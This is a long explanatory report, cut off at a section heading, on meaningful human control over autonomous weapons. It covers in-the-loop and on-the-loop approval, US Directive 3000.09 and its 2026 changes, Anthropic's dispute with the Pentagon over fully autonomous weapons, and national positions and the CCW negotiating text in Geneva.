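# Meaningful human control over automated weapons, and whether one operator can authorise fire across many weapon types

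## What it means to authorise a machine to fire

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep substantive, not just formal, control over the force that weapons apply. Campaigners brought the phrase into arms-control diplomacy in 2013, when militaries were increasingly using sensors and software to find and attack targets. In practice, much of the demand concerns authorisation, the human decision that permits a weapon system to apply force, whether to one named target or to a class of targets within set limits. A soldier who lets a gun turret shoot at the truck on her screen authorises force against one target. A commander who launches a munition to hunt for radar transmitters inside a marked area authorises force against a class, without knowing which transmitter it will hit. How much control either has depends on which parts of the attack the machine carries out.

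### The steps of an engagement

Armed forces divide an attack into stages, but their lists differ. For targets that appear during an operation, legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) lists the stages as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Six simpler steps are enough to follow an approval through an attack: detect, identify, select, approve, fire and assess.

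Detection means that a sensor reading stands out from its background, such as a patch of heat on a hillside. Identification assigns the reading to a category, such as a tank, a tractor or a person carrying something long. A machine does this by comparing the reading with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the system treats as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives examples of a profile in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026): the shape, the infrared or radar signature, and the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle.

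Selection means choosing one of the candidates to attack. In a planned NATO operation this takes many people and sometimes a long time. Political guidance limits the kinds of target planners may consider. Analysts locate and describe particular objects, other staff test the intelligence, and a validation stage determines whether each object is a lawful target. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that what they see is the object on the list. When a system selects targets itself in the field, matching a sensor reading to a profile replaces much of this work.

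Approval is a human's permission to use force. Firing follows, and with some weapons people can walk into the area while the munition is in flight. Assessment means checking afterwards what the weapon hit, and it often leads to a decision about whether to attack again.

In every system, however automatic, people choose the criteria that define a target, build the profile, and set how close a match has to be before the weapon fires. Sari concludes that no system identifies or selects targets entirely by itself, and that the useful question is which tasks people finish before they switch it on and which they leave to the machine.

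### In the loop, on the loop, or only at activation

With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before each engagement, but the amount of work the human does varies widely. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, described the drones of their day as remotely piloted aircraft with little automation and a person in control of any weapons use at all times. The crew searches for targets, identifies and selects them, and fires. A person who answers a prompt at a console after software has found, identified and selected the target is also in the loop.

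With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising human stops it. Ships carry guns that work this way against incoming missiles, because a missile can cross the last few kilometres faster than a crew could approve each shot. Some armoured vehicles carry similar active protection systems. The supervisor's silence counts as permission, whether the supervisor agrees or is not paying attention. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised by a human operator who can intervene, with the conspicuous exception of mines.

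In another arrangement, the last thing a person does is activate the weapon, and people often describe the human as out of the loop. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the law of weapons, described an example in a memorandum to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). A commander positions a search area and fires a sensor-fused artillery round into it. The round's sensors look for a defined pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the round strikes the first object that fits. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also fit. Human control lies in the choice of pattern, the size and position of the search area, and the short time for which the sensors work.

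The Israeli Harpy lengthens that time. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on any radar that matches, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. Approval therefore comes before detection, identification and selection instead of after them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

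An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to apply force to it. The definition depends on what the system does, not on how it looks or how sophisticated its software is. The ICRC does not require artificial intelligence and counts mines as crude autonomous weapons. A ship's gun meets the definition in automatic mode, even if a sailor watches over it, but not in a mode that waits for the sailor to approve each target.

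States have argued for years over which verbs should describe these weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the expert group that negotiates on them in Geneva, refers to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system can still fit this description if a human set the parameters of the target. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, the chair distinguishes between a particular formation that the attackers have picked out and a category within which the system determines what to strike. Only the second involves autonomous selection. He also stressed that the wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a robot able to fire without approval would seem to fit the description even if its owners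 always kept the approval step switched on.

A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon so long as its crew picks the targets. Autonomy in navigation or in locking on to a chosen target does not count, so the drone may fly itself between waypoints or hold its aim on a vehicle the crew has marked. Software that only recommends targets, which militaries call a decision support system, also falls outside the definition, because a person still decides. In practice, if that person accepts every recommendation, the software differs from an autonomous weapon only by a key press and whatever thought the person gives the decision beforehand.

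### Three duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on human beings. Three of them govern any attack.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants, at military objectives, and at civilians for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.
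- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and to choose means and methods that keep expected civilian harm to a minimum. As the ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the organisation's blog, puts the further point, they must also cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances or information change.

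All of these depend on facts about a particular place and time, and the approver can use only the facts available at the moment of approval. Sari's Lieber Institute article splits the attacker's duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one about to be struck. A rocket launcher is a military objective by its nature, but the attacker must still establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a civilian van. A person who picks the target can complete all four parts before firing, but a person who approves only at activation cannot complete the fourth, because there is no particular object yet.

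Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may make any of the legal checks an attack requires. The ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike it could make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari replies that nobody can verify an object that has not yet appeared, so reserving every legal determination to humans would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. He would let the machine carry out parts of the check, provided the operator can predict how it will perform them and account for them afterwards. His objection is sound for individual objects. The ICRC's approach is strongest for targets such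 as warships and active military radars, whose legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike, and weakest for people, who can surrender or be wounded in that interval. Both positions assume that a person who authorises a class of targets has not checked the particular target the weapon will hit.

### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less categorical. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own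 sensors, without a supervisor's authorisation, and this would be legal if the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of the law.

Article 36 published its reply, *Killer Robots* (2013), on 23 April 2013. It also hosted the London launch of the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that day, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The reply welcomed the minister's promise but pointed out that the pledge excludes nothing if setting parameters counts as control, because nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters at all. The government soon gave an example of the problem. In the June debate recorded in the UK Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister repeated the pledge and added that some defensive systems could already operate in automatic mode, though always with a person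 setting the parameters.

In place of bare "human control" the organisation asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It wanted the operator to have adequate information about the target area, the reason the system had suggested that target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who judged the information and carried out the attack should answer for the outcome. In a background paper of April 2016, Article 36 reduced the idea to two premises:

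1. A machine that applies force without any human control whatsoever is broadly considered unacceptable.
2. A human who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

Few governments publicly dispute the first premise, and the 2013 memorandum to diplomats predicted that none was likely to. The argument depends mainly on the second, which implies that having a human somewhere in the process is not enough, even when that human is in the loop. The memorandum had made the same point with the example of an operator who approves every engagement but controls none of them, because the operator presses the button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

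Critics object that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 concedes this, but adds that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spell out the control they require. The adjective marks a threshold for states to define. That is a fair answer about the adjective, but the rest of the phrase has also become less clear. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the original phrase, which left open whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack.

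The lost words had a purpose, because an attack is the unit to which the three duties apply, and one attack may include several shots at several objects. If commanders may treat a week of searching across a province as one attack, a single approval covers whatever the machine hits that week. Article 36 feared that the definition of an attack would gradually widen in this way, and argued that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from the same two premises but extends control from the design and testing of a weapon to the inquiry after its use. Philosophers and engineers have since developed fuller theories of what control requires.

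### One robot, three weapons

In an invented case, an infantry unit has a tracked ground robot that can carry a rifle, a mortar or a door-breaching charge. Its operator sits in a vehicle several hundred metres away and watches the robot's camera and thermal images on a screen. The software detects, identifies and selects targets, then waits for approval to fire, so the operator is in the loop. The robot stops in front of a house. On the screen, a box appears around a figure at an upstairs window, with the label "armed person" and a button to approve fire.

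If the robot carries the rifle, the operator has to judge whether the figure is a fighter, whether he is surrendering, and who might be standing behind him. If it carries the mortar, the operator sees the same figure and label, but the shell takes time to arrive and throws fragments in every direction, so the operator also has to consider the next room, the yard and the street. If it carries the breaching charge, the box is around the front door, and the blast endangers anyone behind the door, where the camera cannot see.

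Switching from the rifle to the mortar hardly changes the question of distinction at the window, but it changes proportionality and precautions a great deal, because both depend on how far the force spreads and on whether a weapon with a narrower effect would do. Article 36 wrote in 2016 that people who plan an attack need to know whether a weapon produces a wide blast with fragments or applies its force narrowly. An operator who knows rifles well but mortars poorly could press the same button for the mortar with the same care and understand much less of what she had permitted, and she might see nothing on the screen to alert her. The case therefore raises the questions of when one approval is meaningful and whether the answer still holds when the weapon changes.

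## What national rules require of the human

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, so the rules on who must approve their fire come from the general law of armed conflict and from whatever rules each government sets for its own forces. The United States has published unusually detailed rules in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. A Pentagon working group led by Paul Scharre, who later co-authored the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, wrote the first version in 2012. Scharre (2023) published an annotated copy of the current version, which took effect in January 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). It added ethical principles and a flow chart but did not forbid autonomous weapons.

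### The wording of the American directive

The central policy of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the people who build and buy autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that the design allows commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive separately requires anyone who authorises the use of, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

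The Pentagon policy's glossary defines terms as minor as "operating state" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The policy also doesn't tie that judgment to a particular shot. A commander can exercise judgment over the use of force by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search, and an operator can do so by picking out a single truck. Pentagon officials decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon.

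Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring fresh approval during an attack. The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. Developers must also reduce the chance of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", a standard that allows some mistakes.

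The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters therefore seems to fall outside it, however heavily staff rely on the recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

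### When an operator has selected the target

How much scrutiny a weapon receives depends mainly on whether it is semi-autonomous or autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, given earlier, applies whether or not a supervisor can override the weapon.

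A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a class of targets, such as a model of tank. One decision by an operator can therefore cover a dozen tanks in a column and leave the weapon semi-autonomous, whereas a munition like the Harpy would be autonomous. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible, though not necessarily certain, that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on.

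The invented robot outside the house is close to this boundary. The definition appears to make it semi-autonomous, because the operator keeps control of the decision and so selects the target when she presses the button. Without the button, the same robot would be autonomous and would need approval from senior officials before anyone could field it. The classification does not depend on how long the operator looks at the screen before pressing.

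The two definitions also use different tests. Autonomous weapons are defined by what they can do, and semi-autonomous weapons by how people intend to use them. A robot whose software could fire unprompted, but whose owners never intend to use that mode, seems to meet both definitions. The Department of Defense goes by intention in such a case, because it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. The chair of the Geneva talks instead stressed capability, whatever the designers intended.

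### Senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the fielding decision.

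Before development, these officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that realistic tests are planned. Before fielding, they verify that tests and demonstrations have confirmed this, that the operators' training is adequate, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The officials approve a type of weapon for a range of uses, possibly years before anyone fires it, and they have no part in approving an attack.

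The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that strike materiel, meaning equipment and not people, to defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number;
- operator-supervised weapons that strike materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
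- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision fits the exemption for crewed platforms. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, even under supervision, or one that goes out to destroy vehicles in enemy territory. The directive allows both of these weapons only if the senior officials approve them. Commanders also need that approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

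In cases of urgent military need, any one of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the review and its criteria, but not the general policy that weapons must allow human judgment. Under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, archived by AGORA, the secretary must now notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The same duty applies under any successor directive.

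Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not say whether any had. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports the same refusals that autumn, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still largely unforthcoming. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or perhaps officials carried it out in secret. Either way, the public record gives no evidence of what officials have treated as an appropriate level of judgment.

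### Changed weapons and trained operators

A modified weapon that already has senior approval needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the approval no longer fits. A change of munition is not on that list, though it could give the weapon a new mission or target set.

Changes too small to trigger a review still require testing. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, engineers must check after each further change that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states (conditions the system can be in). The director of operational test and evaluation can order extra tests of how the weapon behaves in each new state. If a change alters how the system moves between states, the whole weapon may have to repeat operational testing.

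The armed services must also certify that operators have learned a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics well enough to exercise appropriate judgment. They must periodically check that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to disrupt it. Certification applies to a system, but the Department of Defense does not make clear whether a robot whose rifle is replaced with a mortar is still the same system.

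### No duty to approve each shot

Journalists sometimes describe the Pentagon's rules as allowing a weapon to engage only after a human approves, and officials have encouraged that reading. A defence official said in a statement printed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

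The text contains no such rule, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets without further action by an operator, and the senior review is a procedure for approving such weapons. Defensive weapons that choose their own targets under supervision are exempt from the review. The official would be right in the looser sense that a commander or operator always decides to use the weapon. But that decision may come at activation, before the weapon has found a target, and authorisation at that stage does not put a human in the loop.

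If officials follow the directive, people will have considered an autonomous weapon's limits, tested it and trained its operators before it goes to war. These steps could prevent more mistakes than a hurried confirmation at a console, but they differ from the protection the press describes.

### The doctrine and the memorandum of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures its forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may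 require "completely autonomous systems".

A human who monitors an action that a machine has begun would be on the loop. The passage is a forecast and does not permit commanders to use such a system now. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

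Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The official did not define a critical decision. The statement is hard to reconcile with the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons, which select and strike targets, unless the department regards those weapons as something other than AI. The official was describing practice, which the department can change without rewriting a rule.

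On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The secretary must then review it every year. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable.

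The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that fires unless its supervisor steps in could satisfy that definition, because the definition does not require prior approval. The Pentagon could therefore weaken the directive's language on human judgment and still comply with the memorandum, although the memorandum does not order it to do so.

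The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 version remains the latest available text.

Members of Congress had questioned the haste. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in host countries. He also worried that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded weapons so that allies would withdraw American access to their bases. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less concerned about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he also urged Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate's draft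 defence bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, like the directive, does not define those levels.

### Whether the new command changes who approves

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times) describes it as a way to build and provide robotic systems across the armed forces. The command grew out of a smaller office that Hegseth had ordered in July, with a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The command is still a plan, and a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for its initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous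 Warfare Command*).

Nothing published about the command changes who authorises an attack. Its mission covers building and sustaining unmanned systems and integrating the forces that use them. An October letter from the project's leaders, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, would give regional commanders more freedom to choose their systems. Those commanders must already follow the directive when they use autonomous weapons.

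The command could still affect how a weapon is tested before it reaches them. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If Congress adopted the proposal, an organisation meant to field robots quickly would also help judge whether they are ready.

A Pentagon memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September orders faster approval of counter-drone systems, including legal reviews within ten days and interim approvals where tests show low or manageable risk. It leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Many counter-drone weapons strike equipment to defend a base or vehicle, so they can qualify for the exemptions from senior review if an operator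 supervises them. Exempt weapons depend more on the accelerated safety and legal checks.

### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tried to set a stricter rule. It supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in its 2026 operations against Iran. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on use. Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

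This condition was stricter than the directive, which allows a person to activate a weapon that then chooses its own targets with no further human decision. If the Pentagon's statement that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions is accurate, the condition would have restricted it little in practice at the time. The disagreement would then be mainly about who may set the limit and what happens when military practice changes. Anthropic's reliability argument would also lapse once the models were good enough, whereas the demand for a final human decision would not.

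In its June memorandum, the White House orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic.

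Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reads these provisions as ending contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). That reading goes somewhat beyond the memorandum's wording, which refers to a company's capability to prevent use. A contract clause that forbids a use does not by itself give the company the technical means to stop it. Agencies could still apply the provisions as the firm expects.

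In favour of the government's view, commanders need to know that a tool will work in combat, and elected officials answer for the use of force in a way that a company does not. In the supplier's favour, it may know the model's failures better than the customer does. But a supplier's condition is a limited safeguard because it covers only that company's products. The memorandum also directs agencies to buy from several suppliers, so the Pentagon could turn to one that sets no such condition.

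### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean that a person supervises the system in real time or exercises control by setting its operational parameters. The policy openly accepts the reading of human control that Article 36 had objected to in 2013. The ministry decides whether setting parameters is enough in a given context, much as the Pentagon decides what "appropriate levels" means.

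China has a very narrow definition of the weapons it objects to. In a 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks, it described lethal autonomous weapons as having, among other features, no human intervention during the whole task and no way to stop them once started. In a 2022 paper, it treated weapons with those features as unacceptable and others that stay under human control as acceptable. A weapon that picks its own targets but can be switched off could therefore count as acceptable.

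Russia accepts in its Geneva papers that humans should keep control of such weapons, but would let each state decide what form that control takes. Israel has spoken there of human judgment across a weapon's life cycle, from development to use, which allows much of the judgment to come before an attack. These diplomatic positions reveal little about the orders that Chinese, Russian or Israeli operators receive.

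### Who approves what

| Rule | Who must approve | What they approve | When | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, semi-autonomous weapon | Operator | An individual target or a discrete group | Before the weapon engages it | No senior review if no autonomous mode is intended |
| US, autonomous weapon | Three senior officials | The type of weapon and its intended uses | Before formal development and again before fielding | Waiver for urgent military need, reported to Congress |
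| US, use of an approved autonomous weapon | Commander or operator | Use within set limits | Before or at activation | Further operator input, or breaking off, if the weapon cannot keep within its limits |
| US, supervised defence against materiel | Officials in the ordinary acquisition process; a supervising operator can intervene | The type of weapon | Before fielding; intervention during use | No senior review |
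| Anthropic's condition | A human | The final decision to use force | Before force is used | None reported |
| UK | A person whose involvement suits the context | Supervised use, or the operating parameters | During use or beforehand | Setting parameters can suffice |
| China | Not specified | Not specified | Human control must remain possible during the task | Objects only to a narrow class of weapons |
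| Russia | Left to each state | Left to each state | Left to each state | Left to each state |
| Israel | Not specified | Human judgment over the life cycle | From development to use | Not specified |

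## What the international negotiating text requires

Governments discuss common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and each of its five protocols covers particular types. It has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. In 2016 they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group decides by consensus, so any government can keep a sentence out of its reports. In Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a former member of the American delegation recalls that the group often agrees on wording only late on the last night, when it drops other long-debated provisions.

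Under its mandate for 2024 to 2026, the group had to formulate elements of "an instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty or a voluntary code. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered states' proposals into a rolling text and revised it during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025 led to a draft report in July 2026 and then to the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September. Neither the rolling text nor the report is legally binding.

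### Which weapons the text covers

The final report, like the December text of the CCW GGE on LAWS, describes the weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group considered proposals to define them by their purpose or primary function instead, but did not adopt any.

The chair's distinction between a chosen formation and a category of targets brings the report close to the American directive, which treats weapons sent against a chosen formation as semi-autonomous. During the last week, Israel welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to the draft, according to another United Nations transcript. The chair said that capability also governs the manner of engagement. A robot able to kill would therefore seem to remain covered even when its crew uses it only to damage equipment.

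Under this description, a robot that cannot fire until its operator presses a button does not engage targets without intervention, so the Geneva text does not apply to it. Oddly, the text does regulate machines whose operators may never see a target. An operator who must approve every shot must still obey the law of armed conflict, but the text contains no guidance on how much she must know before she presses the button.

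### What human control includes

Under the December text, lawful use of these weapons needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure it through several measures, and the list is open-ended:

- They should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- They should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
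- They should prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- They should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself.
- They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The measures set no numerical limits. Planners could let a weapon operate for ten minutes over a runway or ten days over a province, provided that the people responsible could still anticipate and control what it did. The measure on deactivation offers alternatives, so a weapon out of radio contact could comply by having a timer that disables it, even though nobody could call off a particular strike.

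The central phrase changed over the summer. According to Just Security's backgrounder, the July draft called for "human judgment and control with regard to LAWS" and added that this "does not imply constant direct human control". The control a weapon needed would depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

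The delegates seem to have applied the word "human" only to judgment, not to control. At a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, both the chair and the American delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". On a strict reading, an automatic cut-off could supply the control while a person supplied only the judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reads the final report more generously, as affirming that both must be human.

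Italy's delegate added at the same meeting that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had earlier put this question to delegations, asking whether people could sometimes exercise control before the system selects and engages a target. If Italy's account is right, the group answered yes, and a commander who activates a weapon and then waits can satisfy the text.

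| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Outcome, September 2026 | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target, time, area, number of engagements | States should restrict them | Not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch lists | Planning |
| Use only against military objects | States should restrict use to them | Gone by the July draft | Planning |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France | Design and use |
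| Deactivation | By a person in time, or automatic | Not among the listed cuts | Design and use |
| Training | For operators and the chain of command | Not among the listed cuts | Before use |
| Capabilities, limits and effects | People understand them | People can understand them | Testing and training |
| Legal review of a new weapon | States should conduct one | Kept, within each state's own obligations | Before use |
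| Legal review of a modified weapon | States should conduct one if the change is significant | Unresolved | After the change |
| Human approval of each target | No requirement | No requirement; control may be indirect | Each engagement |

The limits on targets and time probably survived because they were not new. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group had already agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and should train operators adequately. Some detail may still have been cut, since Panama complained after the adoption that there was no guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

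Most of these provisions are for engineers, lawyers and planners to carry out, but a few in the December text would also help the operator at a console. States should provide interfaces that operators can understand, and should reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The chain-of-command measure comes closest to requiring approval of each target, because a human must assess the legal obligations. But that assessment may cover a whole mission, and the text does not require a new one when a particular target appears.

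### What the group cut

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and explained his changes in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph on the manufacture and transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. He found no verb that everyone accepted, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

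A smaller change in the same draft matters more to anyone who must approve fire. The December version required states to ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that the people concerned understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. The chair changed this to require only that they can understand them, explaining that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. He was right, but a government could meet the new standard with an accurate manual and a sound test report, even if the operator had understood neither.

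According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also leaves out ethical considerations and the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. The ICRC had warned against part of this in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which called adequate predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. A commander who approves only at activation cannot see the targets, so her approval is informed only to the extent that she can predict what the weapon will do. The final report may still address some of these concerns indirectly, because it keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

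Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria complained more diplomatically that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate had described his concerns on 3 September as technical. He wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly what was not law, because the states present belong to different treaties. Those concerns would explain a softer verb in a paragraph on existing law, but they are a weaker reason for deleting predictability.

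### When the weapon on the platform changes

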